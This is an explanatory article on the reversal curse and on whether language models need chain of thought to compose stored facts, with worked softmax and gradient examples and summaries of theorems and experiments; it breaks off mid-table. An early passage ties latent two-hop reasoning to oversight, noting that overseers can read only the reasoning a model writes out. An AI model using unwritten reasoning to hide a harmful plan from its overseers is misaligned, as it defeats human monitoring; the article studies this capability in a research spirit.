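# The Reversal Curse and Whether Language Models Need Chain of Thought to Compose Learned Facts

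## Facts, next-token prediction and chain of thought

The reversal curse is a failure of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model that has learned from its training text that Tom is the parent of John often cannot answer the question "Whose child is John?" In a similar failure, a model that has learned from separate texts that A leads to B and that B leads to C often cannot infer that A leads to C unless it first writes down B. Researchers call such written intermediate steps a chain of thought.

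Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, traced both failures to how training changes a model's weights. Their proofs cover very small models, and it is less clear how much carries over to large ones. Whether models need chain of thought has some practical importance. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) note in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* that a human overseer can read only the reasoning a model writes out. If models had to write out a two-step inference, that would be some evidence that they must also write out the longer reasoning behind a harmful plan.

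### From tokens to probabilities

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, the vocabulary. The vocabulary of a large model may run to 100,000 tokens. Five are enough to work through by hand: the names Ann, Ben and Cat, and two tokens that stand for relations. Let the first relation token, →, mean "is the parent of", and let the training text consist of two sentences:

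Ann → Ben

Ben → Cat

An autoregressive model predicts each token from the tokens before it. Given "Ann →", a well-trained model puts nearly all its probability on "Ben". Most autoregressive models today are transformers, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes as the standard architecture for large language models.

A transformer first looks up each input token in a table that stores a vector, or list of numbers, for every token. This vector is the token's embedding. The embeddings then pass through a fixed sequence of layers. In the version that Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, an attention step in each layer adds to each position's vector a weighted mixture of information from other positions. A small feed-forward network then adjusts each vector separately. In the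 attention step, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, a restriction that *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) calls future masking. So when the model reads "Ann → Ben", nothing about Ben can enter the vectors at Ann's position.

After the last layer, an output matrix turns the vector at the final position into one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function makes probabilities of them: it takes the exponential of each logit and divides by the sum over the whole vocabulary. Writing l(y | x) for the logit of token y after input x,

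p(y | x) = exp(l(y | x)) / Σ exp(l(v | x)), where the sum runs over every token v.

If all five logits are 0, each token has probability 1/5. If Ben's logit rises to 2 and the others stay at 0, Ben's probability rises to about 65%, and each of the other four falls to about 9% only because Ben's rose. Adding the same constant to all the logits doesn't change the probabilities, as *When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?* (2026) notes, so they depend only on the differences between logits.

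### What training adjusts

The model's weights are the numbers in its embedding table, layers and output matrix. Training starts from weights that contain no facts and adjusts them to make the training text more probable. The cross-entropy loss measures progress. For a single prediction, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. The loss is 1.61 at a probability of 20%, 0.43 at 65% and 0 at 100%.

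A gradient step works out, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient of the loss.

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Developers repeat this update over a very large body of text in a stage called pretraining. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Many of the experiments on these failures use fine-tuning to teach a model invented facts.

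In ordinary training, the model learns to predict each token from the tokens before it, and every position contributes to the loss (*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, 2025). On the sentence "Ann → Ben", it learns to predict → after "Ann" and Ben after "Ann →". Zhu and colleagues count only the second prediction in their analysis of one-layer transformers, and the five-token example also includes only that one. Either way, the loss on this sentence has no term for predicting Ann after Ben. A gradient step might still raise the score for Ann after Ben as a side effect, because all predictions share the same weights. Whether it does depends on how the model is built and what else it has learned.

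### Stored facts and facts in the prompt

After training, a model no longer has access to the training sentences, only to its weights. If those weights produce "Ben" after "Ann →", the model has stored the fact. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example that a model is likely to continue "The capital of Hungary is" with "Budapest", though the prompt doesn't mention that city.

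A model can also take a fact from the prompt, the text that a user supplies along with the question. This is usually called in-context learning, which is slightly misleading because the model's weights don't change. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the unchanged weights as a main difference from pretraining and fine-tuning. The fact is available only while it is in the context window, the stretch of text the model can take as input.

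A model's stored facts can conflict with its prompt. Fouilhé and colleagues gave 31 models prompts that first assert a false capital, such as London for Poland, and then ask for the capital of the same country. Larger models tended to favour the stored answer over the one in the prompt, but changing only the wording of the question could shift the outcome by tens of percentage points. To test what a model has stored, an experimenter therefore has to keep the fact, and preferably any hint of it, out of the prompt.

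This distinction determines whether the reversal curse appears. If the prompt includes "Ann → Ben" and asks for Ben's parent, Ann's name is already among the input tokens, where attention can retrieve it. If the prompt contains only the question, the model has to retrieve the name from its weights. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared the two situations on one set of invented celebrities. Reversal was nearly perfect with the facts in the prompt and close to zero after plain fine-tuning. Both failures therefore concern facts stored in the weights.

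### Two questions for the five-token model

A stored fact links a source to a target by some relation. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) writes it as a triplet, such as (John Lennon, spouse, Yoko Ono). A single link is a one-hop fact, and a question that needs only that link is a one-hop question. For example, "Ann →" is a one-hop question whose answer is Ben.

Suppose training has succeeded on both sentences, so the model gives Ben after "Ann →" and Cat after "Ben →". To test whether it can also go from Ben back to Ann, let the second relation token be ←, meaning "is the child of". The prompt is "Ben ←" and the correct continuation is Ann. This question still has one hop, but in the opposite direction to the training sentence.

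The other question is whether the model can go from Ann to Cat without writing Ben. In this second version of the example, the second relation token is now ⇒ and means "is the grandparent of". The prompt is "Ann ⇒" and the right continuation is Cat. Each version has five tokens, and Zhu and colleagues likewise use separate datasets for the two failures. This is a two-hop question because answering it requires both stored links. Ben, the entity the links share, is the bridge entity.

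Two-hop questions about the real world have the same structure. Completing "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is" requires one link from the song to John Lennon and another from Lennon to Yoko Ono. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) uses prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge is Stevie Wonder. If the network joins the two links internally without writing the bridge, it has performed latent composition. A correct answer does not by itself establish this, because Yoko Ono's name may well have appeared next to the title *Imagine* in the training text, and a memorised association would give the same answer without using the links through Lennon. Balesni and colleagues therefore also used invented people. In their example, Russ is married to Hay, Hay was born in a city called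 Showing, and no pretraining text links Russ to Showing.

The five-token model's two training sentences don't establish what ← or ⇒ means, so a failure on either question would be unsurprising. In their experiments, Zhu and colleagues add other entities with a complete set of training sentences, covering both directions in the reversal experiment and all three links in the two-hop experiment. A model could in principle learn from these what the second relation token means and apply it to the held-out cases. The theorems of Zhu and colleagues also assume a vocabulary far larger than 100 tokens, so the five-token model illustrates the arithmetic but doesn't prove the general case.

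A network's expressivity, meaning what it could compute, is also different from learnability, meaning what training leads it to compute. Someone could set the weights of a modest transformer by hand so that "Ben ←" gives Ann and "Ann ⇒" gives Cat. The difficulty is finding such weights by gradient descent on "Ann → Ben" and "Ben → Cat".

### What writing Ben changes

To produce more than one token, a model appends the token it has just chosen to its input and runs again. Chain of thought uses this loop to write intermediate steps before the answer. Li and colleagues define it as feeding the sequence so far, including everything the model has written, back into the same network with the same weights at each step. A direct answer omits the intermediate tokens. For example, Balesni and colleagues ask in which city Russ's spouse was born. With chain of thought, the model writes that Russ is married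 to Hay, who was born in Showing. For the direct answer, their instructions forbid any other text, so the model has to produce "Showing" immediately.

In the five-token case, the model first completes "Ann →" with Ben, then uses Ben to start a new prompt, "Ben →", which it completes with Cat. It saw both sentences in training. This splits the two-hop question into two one-hop questions, each in the direction the model learned, so no weight has to link Ann to Cat.

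Writing out the intermediate step also helps because a transformer runs its layers in a fixed order. Suppose a deeper transformer stores the link from Ann to Ben in layer 20 and the link from Ben to Cat in layer 10. When it answers directly, it doesn't retrieve Ben until layer 20, and the pass can't return to layer 10 to use the second link. Balesni and colleagues use the same pair of layers to explain why two stored facts have to be in the right order. If the model writes Ben first, Ben's embedding enters at the bottom of the stack as an ordinary input token, and layer 10 can then supply the link to Cat.

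If Ann's link were stored in layer 10 and Ben's in layer 20 instead, a single pass could in principle do both lookups. But layer 20 would also have to respond to Ben in the internal form that layer 10 produces, which may differ from the form Ben has as a written token.

Later positions can use earlier ones through attention, but attention only carries information up from one layer to the next. According to Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, the written token is the only way for a result from a deep layer of a standard transformer to reach a shallower one. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, whereas the vector it came from holds hundreds or thousands of numbers. That is enough for the two-hop question, where the token only has to identify Ben. Tirosh and colleagues build models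 with an additional channel that returns a richer signal to the bottom of the stack, so the limit does not apply to those models in the same form.

A chain of thought also lets a transformer do more calculations one after another. Without it, the model's depth limits how many it can do, and Li and colleagues show that intermediate tokens lift this limit. Two lookups require little of a network with dozens of layers, so limited depth alone can hardly explain a failure on "Ann ⇒".

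Written reasoning gives a model extra computation and also puts Ben on the page. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) separates these two benefits, using mostly one-hop questions and models whose written reasoning can be switched on or off. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, gave 26.2% accuracy on one set of 1,000 factual questions, compared with 20.6% without reasoning. This filler never matched real reasoning. Giving the model a short list of facts from the real reasoning, with reasoning switched off, recovered most of the gain in the paper's main measure, the chance that at least one of many sampled answers is right. Filler written after "Ann ⇒" would likewise give the network more passes through its layers, but it would not put Ben among the inputs.

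## The reversal curse and the evidence for it

Suppose a model has learned to give Ben after "Ann →". If it has the reversal curse, Ann is no more likely after "Ben ←" than any other name. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, define the failure by this comparison. For a model trained on sentences of the form "name is description", the condition is:

p(correct name | description) ≤ p(random name | description).

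This measures more than whether the model answers correctly. Training might raise Ann's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand, and the model would still get the question wrong if another name scored higher. But that model wouldn't have the reversal curse, because the definition requires that it has learned nothing about the reverse direction.

The definition assumes that the model has learned the forward fact. If it can't complete "Ann →" either, its recall is weak. The definition also assumes that the reverse question has a definite answer. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, write a fact as aRb and its reverse as bR⁻¹a, where R⁻¹ is the inverse of R. Many true sentences have no useful inverse. Zhu and colleagues give the example "John is tall". A model that learned to continue "tall is" with "John" would have learned nonsense.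 Other inverses have several right answers, since a parent may have more than one child. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, therefore consider only reverse questions whose answer follows from the forward fact.

Next-token prediction rewards a model for predicting what people write, not for drawing logical conclusions. Berglund and colleagues argue that it should still favor reversal, because people often vary the order of a sentence. A text that contains "Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany" is more likely than most to contain a sentence that puts the office before the name. A model that had learned this pattern would also raise the probability of the reversed sentence, and so would predict its training text better.

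### Invented people described in one order

To control whether the name or the description came first in the training data, Berglund and colleagues used invented people, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time", and Uriah Hawthorne, the composer of "Abyssal Melodies". They had GPT-4 generate the names and descriptions, paired them at random and divided the resulting facts into three sets of 30. One set always put the name first and another always put the description first. The third gave each fact in both orders, in separate documents, so that the models could learn from examples that such facts are reversible. Each fact had 30 paraphrases in each order used, for a total of 3,600 short training documents.

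The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 models of four sizes on these documents and tested them with new prompts. When the prompt followed the order of the training sentences, the largest model, with 175 billion weights, gave the right name for 96.7% of prompts about the description-first facts and the right description for 50.0% of prompts about the name-first facts. The second score is lower partly because a description is harder to match word for word. When the prompt reversed the order, the scores were 0.1% and 0.0%.

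Using the name-first facts, Berglund and colleagues then compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random one in 12 training runs, three for each model size. In one run of the largest model, the average log-probability was −10.47 for the correct name and −10.28 for a random name. Both correspond to a probability of roughly 3 in 100,000. No run showed a statistically significant difference, and in 11 of the 12 the correct name was slightly less likely than the random one.

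With only 30 names, this test isn't very sensitive. Judging by the reported p-values, it could detect a difference in a single run of the largest model only if the correct name was at least about three times as likely as the random name. But even tripling a probability of 3 in 100,000 would make no practical difference, and the averages don't show even a small rise.

To see whether the failure would persist, Berglund and colleagues varied the learning rate and batch size, tried a Llama model with 7 billion weights, and ran a separate experiment in which they trained models on question-and-answer pairs for up to 20 passes through the data. The models failed on the reverse order each time.

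Lampinen and colleagues got their near-zero score when they fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash, a commercial Google model, in a repeat of the main experiment. Guessing would have given 25%, because they scored the correct name against three wrong ones. The model did worse because it always chose names that had followed a description in training, whatever the question. A score of zero on such a test therefore reflects a bias towards other names as well as a missing reverse link, which is one reason to look at probabilities and not only accuracy.

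Lampinen and colleagues also found a partial exception. They fine-tuned the model on an invented hierarchy of 110 categories with nonsense names, in which, for example, "gruds" are a type of "abmes". With fine-tuning alone, the model did somewhat better than chance on reversals. They suggest that other facts in the training data helped indirectly. A model trained on both "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings" can associate eagles with birds without reversing the first sentence. If so, the curse is most visible for isolated facts and may be hidden when the training data covers a subject well.

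### Celebrities and their parents

Berglund and colleagues also tested for the reversal curse in facts GPT-4 had learned in ordinary training. They took the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film site IMDb and asked GPT-4 for their parents. It named 79% of the parents, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. They then asked it to name a child of each parent. It named the celebrity for only 33% of the pairs, even though they asked ten times per pair and counted one right answer as a success. (A figure in the same paper gives 28%, possibly an average over the ten attempts.) For example, GPT-4 could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Cruise when asked for her son.

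The 79% covers all the parents, but the 33% covers only pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in the other direction. On those pairs the comparison is 100% with 33%, and selecting them this way somewhat overstates the gap. GPT-4 may also have declined to answer some questions because OpenAI had trained it not to reveal information about individuals. Berglund and colleagues therefore tested Llama-1 models, which had no such fine-tuning, and found that they were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

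A more serious problem is that the researchers didn't know how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training text. Most of the celebrities' parents aren't famous, so people probably write "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" much more often than the reverse. The training text may have contained too few examples of the second order. Berglund and colleagues suspect this, and it fits with the reversal curse, because the imbalance would matter much less if a model could learn a fact in one order and recall it in the other.

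The imbalance limits what the celebrity questions can show. Some of GPT-4's 33% score may come from text that put the parent first, so the score doesn't measure how well it reverses a fact it has seen in only one order. The experiment with invented people avoids this problem because the model had seen no reverse-order sentences about them.

More training text might not correct the imbalance. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the failure persists even with trillions of training tokens because of Zipf's law, the tendency for a few items to account for most mentions while most items are rare. A fact that appears only a few times may well appear in only one order.

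### Word order in pretraining

Fine-tuning on 3,600 short documents is very different from pretraining. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) found a related effect in pretrained models with up to 52 billion weights. An influence function estimates, without retraining the model, how much adding a particular passage to the training data would change the probability of a particular output.

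Researchers looked for the training passages that most influenced a model to complete "The first President of the United States was" with "George Washington". These passages consistently mentioned the office before the name. The researchers then wrote sentences about a fictional president, Zorald Pfaff of the Republic of Astrobia, and estimated how each would affect the model's ability to name him when given his office. Sentences that put the office first had a high influence across a range of wordings, while "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia", which puts the name first, had much less.

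They then removed the office from the reversed sentence, and the sentence's influence didn't change. Its influence seems to have come only from the words "Zorald Pfaff", which made that name more likely in general. The comparison with random names in Berglund and colleagues' experiment guards against the same effect, because the random names also come from the fine-tuning data.

Translation showed a similar pattern. For a prompt that asked for a translation from English to Mandarin, the most influential passages mostly had the English first. Grosse and colleagues report that swapping the two languages cut the influence at least tenfold, although in one example they print it fell only from 0.116 to 0.030.

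These estimates rest on several approximations, and Berglund and colleagues point out that outsiders can't easily check them because the models are private. The evidence is still useful because it concerns pretraining and comes from a quite different method.

### Reversal within the prompt

Zhu and colleagues include a small control experiment in which the model sees the forward fact immediately before the reverse question. Every sentence has seven tokens:

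A R B ⇔ B R⁻¹ A

The token ⇔ stands for equivalence. One version had 100 A entities and ten B entities. For each A, the researchers trained the model on seven of the ten possible pairs and held out the other three. The model also learned to predict the final A for the held-out pairs, so the reversal curse did not appear.

Zhu and colleagues call these results preliminary. The task is also easy because the last token always repeats the first, so a model can succeed by copying it without learning anything about R⁻¹. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored almost perfectly with all the celebrity facts in its prompt, which is better evidence that a large model can use a stated fact in reverse.

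Not every model can reverse a fact given in its prompt. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) describes a test in which the prompt states who is whose father and then asks for the relation in the opposite direction. GPT-2, a small, early model, strongly favored the wrong name, while the larger Mistral-7B got it right. Because the fact was in the prompt, GPT-2's mistake is not an example of the reversal curse as defined here.

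*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) attributes reversal failures to word order rather than to models not understanding inverse relations, based on controlled experiments designed to separate the two explanations. When the training data included both orders, forward and reverse accuracy were nearly identical on one set of questions.

### Open questions and multiple choice

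Berglund and colleagues mostly asked models to produce the missing name. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, used the same kind of invented celebrities but also gave the models four options to choose from. The table shows their results for an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. The score for open questions measures how many words of the correct answer appear in the response. The multiple-choice score is the percentage of correct choices, and guessing would give 25%.

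| Order in training | Question gives | Open question | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Name first | Name | 94.4 | 71.8 |
| Name first | Description | 2.7 | 78.3 |
| Description first | Description | 86.1 | 31.4 |
| Description first | Name | 4.9 | 28.1 |

The model showed the reversal curse on open questions. But with name-first facts, it could usually pick the right name from four options even though it could almost never produce that name unaided. Lin and colleagues found the same pattern in all six models in their main experiment. They conclude that the models do learn that the name and the description belong together, but have difficulty recalling a fact backwards.

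Multiple-choice questions put the correct name in the prompt, so the model can start from each name, recall its description in the order it learned, and compare that with the question. It never has to go from the description to the name. Success on these questions is compatible with the reversal curse as defined, but it counts against the stronger claim that a model trained on "A is B" can't connect the two at all when given "B".

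The description-first facts are more puzzling because the model could produce the name from the description in an open question, yet did little better than guessing when the same name was one of four options. Lin and colleagues attribute this to a "thinking bias", a tendency to start from names. When they asked fine-tuned models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing, the models made a name the subject of that fact in 70% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the question. Starting from a name doesn't help if training has only taught the model to go from descriptions to names. One Llama 2 model had learned that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne, but it wrote that the composer was Xavier Pendleton and chose him.

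These results also make it unlikely that the models chose whichever name had appeared near the description in training. The name and description appeared together in both sets of facts, so that strategy should have worked for both. Training on the description-first facts for 20 passes instead of three left the multiple-choice scores near chance.

### The comparison with people

People also find some things harder to recall backwards. Most recite the alphabet more slowly in reverse, and Berglund and colleagues cite several psychological studies in which backward recall was harder. The reversal curse may therefore be an ordinary feature of memory.

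The size of the effect differs between people and models. A person reciting the alphabet backwards is slow but usually succeeds, whereas the fine-tuned models showed no ability to reverse the facts. Berglund and colleagues say they know of no human ordering effect this stark. They didn't test people on their invented celebrities, though, and reciting a memorised sequence is a different task from naming the composer of a symphony. Someone who has learned that Uriah Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies" could plausibly usually say who composed it, but this comparison doesn't show how large the human asymmetry is for single facts.

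### Models since 2023

The GPT-4 scores are three years old, and it is unclear how the frontier models of 2025 and 2026 would do. There appears to be no published test of those models on the celebrity questions, or on facts newly taught to them in one order. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) still uses GPT-4 and Tom Cruise's mother to illustrate the problem. Lin and colleagues also left open whether the most advanced closed models have the thinking bias they found.

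The curse still appears in recent experiments on smaller models. Jeon and colleagues trained a one-layer autoregressive model on pairs of letters in one order. It reached at least 99.8% accuracy in that order and 0.00% in reverse at all four sequence lengths they tried. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, fine-tuned a pretrained model with 1 billion weights on forward facts alone, and its reverse accuracy stayed near zero. Wang and Sun (2026), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, also treat the failure as a current limitation of transformers and suspect it comes from how these models represent concepts.

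These experiments suggest that ordinary next-token training still produces the failure, at least in small models. They don't measure how often users of current chatbots would encounter it. Developers may have trained the latest systems on more text in both orders, and a model that reasons in writing can list candidate names and check each one in the forward direction. Tom Cruise's mother is no longer a good test because so many papers about the reversal curse now print her name next to her son's. A fair test would need new facts in one order only, answers without written reasoning, and a comparison with random names.

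## Why training on A-to-B leaves B-to-A unlearned

A gradient step on "Ann → Ben" raises the model's score for Ben after Ann. Whether it also raises the score for Ann after Ben depends on which weights produce the two scores. This is very hard to trace in a large transformer, so Zhu and colleagues study two models simple enough to analyze mathematically, a bilinear model with a single weight matrix and a one-layer transformer. In both, the two scores come from different weights, so training on one order barely changes the score for the other. They call this weight asymmetry.

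### The bilinear model

The bilinear model reads one token and predicts the next. Each token has a fixed embedding of d numbers, and the only trainable weights form a d-by-d matrix, Θ. If x is the embedding of the input token and y is the embedding of a candidate next token, the logit of y is

l(y | x) = xᵀΘy.

This multiplies each number in x by each number in y and by the matching entry of Θ, then adds the products. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

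The arithmetic is easiest with one-hot embeddings, where token i has a 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. The formula then picks out a single entry of the matrix. If x is token i and y is token j, the logit of y given x is Θ(i, j) and the logit of x given y is Θ(j, i), and these two entries need not be equal.

For a training pair (x, y), a gradient step with learning rate η adds the following to Θ:

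η x (y − ȳ)ᵀ

Here ȳ is the average of the token embeddings, weighted by the probabilities that the model currently assigns them after x. With one-hot embeddings, only row i changes, because of the factor x. The entry for y in that row rises and all the others fall. The reverse logit, Θ(j, i), is in row j, so it doesn't change.

### Embeddings that barely overlap

Language models usually have far fewer embedding dimensions than tokens, so their embeddings can't all be one-hot. Zhu and colleagues instead draw each embedding at random, scaled to a length of about 1. When the number of dimensions d is large, two such vectors are nearly orthogonal. Their inner product, which would be 0 if they were exactly orthogonal, typically has a size of about 1/√d.

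Some of a training step now leaks into the reverse direction. Putting the update into the formula for the logit shows how much:

change in the forward logit = η (x·x)((y − ȳ)·y)

change in the reverse logit = η (x·y)((y − ȳ)·x)

Early in training, the forward change is close to η. The reverse change contains two small factors, each typically around 1/√d, so it is about η/d. That is roughly a thousandth of the forward change with 768 dimensions and about a twentieth with 20.

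Two theorems turn this into a statement about the whole of training. The dataset has n pairs, for example authors and their books. For every pair except the first, the model trains on both (x, y) and (y, x). For the first pair it trains only on (x₁, y₁), and the test is whether it can predict x₁ from y₁. Let L(t) be the average training loss at time t and let L_rev(t) be the loss on the reverse test. Theorem 1 takes any ε and δ between 0 and 1. If the weights start small and d is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

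L_rev(t) / L_rev(0) ≥ (L(t) / L(0))^ε at every time t.

Both ratios start at 1. A small exponent ε keeps the right-hand side close to 1 even when the training loss has fallen almost to zero. If ε is 0.01 and the training loss has fallen to a thousandth of its starting value, the reverse loss is still at least 93% of its starting value.

The proof compares how fast the training loss and the reverse loss fall. The training loss falls at least about as fast as 1/t. The reverse loss can change only through the leak, so it falls no faster than t raised to a negative exponent close to zero, and a larger d moves that exponent even closer to zero.

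Theorem 2 restates this result for any target training loss c, however small, and any reverse loss C below log(m/2), where m is the vocabulary size. If d is large enough, then with high probability the reverse loss is still above C when the training loss first reaches c. C can be close to log m, the loss from a uniform guess. In a vocabulary of 800 tokens, for example, C could be 5.9. The model would then give the right reverse answer a probability below 0.3%, compared with 0.125% for a uniform guess.

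The theorems also apply to fine-tuning a bilinear model that has already learned to reverse older facts, provided its initial predictions about the new facts are roughly uniform. The model still fails to reverse the new facts.

"Large enough" is a very demanding condition here. The formal version of Theorem 1 requires

d ≥ 10⁶ n⁴ m² log⁴(2m) log(64m²n²/δ) / ε².

For 200 pairs, 800 tokens, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, this comes to about 10²⁸ dimensions, which no real model could have. The theorems therefore show why the leak is small but can't be used to predict its size in a model anyone would train. Zhu and colleagues note that in practice d needs to be only about as large as the logarithm of the vocabulary size. They base this on experiments, though a related lemma supports it by showing that the number of dimensions needed to keep random vectors nearly orthogonal grows only with the logarithm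 of the number of vectors.

### The one-layer transformer

The one-layer transformer predicts the last token of three-token sentences such as "Ann → Ben" from the first two. In the version that Zhu and colleagues analyze, the last input token, here the arrow, attends only to earlier tokens, not to itself. Ann is the only earlier token, so it always gets all the attention.

They then combine the embeddings and the remaining weights into one matrix, Y, with a row and a column for each of the M tokens in the vocabulary. The entry Y(x₁, x) is the logit of token x when the sentence starts with x₁. The prediction is

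p(x | x₁, x₂) = exp(Y(x₁, x)) / Σ exp(Y(x₁, v)), where the sum runs over every token v.

The second token, x₂, doesn't appear on the right-hand side. This model therefore makes the same prediction after "Ben →" as after "Ben ←", so it can't learn what the arrows mean. This doesn't conflict with the theorem's training data, because each entity starts sentences with only one of the two arrows.

Training on a sentence (x₁, x₂, x₃) adds the following to Y:

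η x₁ (x₃ − α)ᵀ

Here x₁ and x₃ are one-hot vectors, and α lists the model's current probabilities for all M tokens. As in the bilinear model, only the row for x₁ changes. In that row, the correct token's entry rises by η times one minus its current probability, and every other token's entry falls by η times its current probability.

Take the five tokens Ann, Ben, Cat, → and ←. Set all 25 entries of Y to 0 and the learning rate to 1. Every token then starts with a probability of 0.2. For "Ann → Ben", the change is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for Ben and 0 − 0.2 = −0.2 for each of the other tokens. After one step, Y is:

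| First token | Ann | Ben | Cat | → | ← |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ann | −0.2 | +0.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Ben | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| → | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ← | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The probability of Ben after "Ann →" is now e^0.8 / (e^0.8 + 4e^−0.2), or about 0.405. A second step on the same sentence raises it to 0.59, and a third raises it to 0.71. The probability of Ann after "Ben ←" stays at 0.2 throughout, because the row for Ben still contains only zeros.

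The other training sentence, "Ben → Cat", does change the row for Ben, but it makes the reverse answer, Ann, less likely. One step adds 0.8 to Cat's entry and subtracts 0.2 from Ann's. The arrow doesn't affect this model's predictions, so after "Ben ←" the probability of Cat rises to 0.405 and the probability of Ann falls to about 0.149.

The example illustrates the update but doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. Zhu and colleagues assume a much larger vocabulary and a learning rate below 1, but not too far below. In their dataset, an entity like Ben, whose reverse question is in the test, never starts a training sentence. They also assume that all the weights start at exactly zero, which they justify by noting that products of random embeddings start close to zero.

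Under these conditions, their Lemma 2 tracks the entries of Y. Suppose the model has taken t steps, one sentence at a time, through N training sentences, so that it has seen each sentence about t/N times. Once t is at least of the order of N ln M / η:

- For a training sentence, Y(x₁, x₃) is at least of the order of ln(Mηt/N), and the other entries in that row have become slightly negative.
- For a held-out reverse sentence, every entry in the row for x₁ is exactly 0.

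The growth is only logarithmic because the steps shrink as the model assigns the correct token a higher probability. In the five-token example, the first three steps add about 0.80, 0.60 and 0.41 to Ben's entry.

Theorem 3 converts these entries into probabilities. With enough training, every training sentence satisfies

p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) ≥ 1 − (M − 1)(Mηt/N)^−c

for some positive constant c. The right-hand side tends to 1 as t grows. For every held-out reverse sentence, p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) ≤ 1/M, which is no better than a uniform guess. The same calculation, row by row, also gives the paper's theorem on why A-to-B and B-to-C don't produce A-to-C.

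Attention plays no role in three-token sentences, so Zhu and colleagues also consider four-token sentences, in which two tokens express the relation and attention is divided between the entity and the first relation token. Under extra assumptions, including that Y learns much faster than the attention weights, attention concentrates on the entity and the probability of the reverse answer again stays at or below 1/M.

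In later papers, Jeon and colleagues prove a similar result for their own one-layer autoregressive model, and Ma and colleagues show that, of the solutions that fit the data, gradient descent tends toward one without the reverse link.

### Pairs seen in both directions

The training data in these proofs also includes many pairs in both directions, such as "Dan → Eve" and "Eve ← Dan", but neither model learns from them that the arrows are inverses.

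In the one-layer model, training on "Dan → Eve" changes only the row for Dan, and training on "Eve ← Dan" changes only the row for Eve. Adding more pairs about other people doesn't change the row for Ben. In the bilinear model, all the pairs share one matrix, but the embeddings barely overlap, so the effect is nearly the same.

Cross-entropy loss doesn't favor learning the rule that each link implies its reverse over storing a list of separate facts. It compares the model's prediction for each training sentence with the correct token, so a model can bring the loss close to zero by storing "Dan → Eve" and "Eve ← Dan" as separate links. Zhu and colleagues describe the rule as a higher-level regularity. In principle, someone could restrict training to weights that obey it, so that learning any fact also taught its reverse. They regard this as extremely difficult in a general language model even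 for one pair of relations, and such a model has to handle many.

The one-layer proof can't show that a more capable network would also miss the rule. Its model ignores the arrow and treats every row separately, so it can't apply what it learns about Dan and Eve to Ann and Ben. Deeper transformers can use the arrow and share weights across entities.

### A test with 24 layers

Zhu and colleagues trained transformers with the GPT-2 architecture from scratch on sentences of the same form. The main version had 24 layers and a vocabulary of 800 tokens, and each entity was a single token. Of the 200 entity pairs, the model trained on 140 in both directions and on the other 60 in one randomly chosen direction, which gave 340 training sentences and 60 held-out reverse questions. The researchers trained the model for 3,000 passes through the data and repeated the training with ten random seeds.

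The models learned the training sentences almost perfectly, but they did no better than a uniform guess on the held-out questions. The probability they assigned to the correct answer stayed the same or fell during training.

Theorem 3 does not predict a fall in probability, since the probability stays at exactly 1/M in the one-layer model. A plausible explanation is that the deeper network learned which tokens tend to follow the arrow and so gave high probability to the wrong entities. Gemini 1.5 Flash made a similar mistake when it chose names that had followed other descriptions.

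A deep transformer has no single matrix Y to inspect, so Zhu and colleagues instead gave the trained model one entity alone and recorded the logit of its partner. The logits were large in both directions for the two-way pairs. For the one-way pairs, they were large in the trained direction and close to zero in the other. Weight asymmetry predicts this pattern, but the logits are model outputs and don't identify which internal weights are responsible.

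The researchers then varied the vocabulary, and with it the amount of data:

| Vocabulary size | Two-way pairs | One-way pairs | Training sentences |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| 50 | 8 | 4 | 20 |
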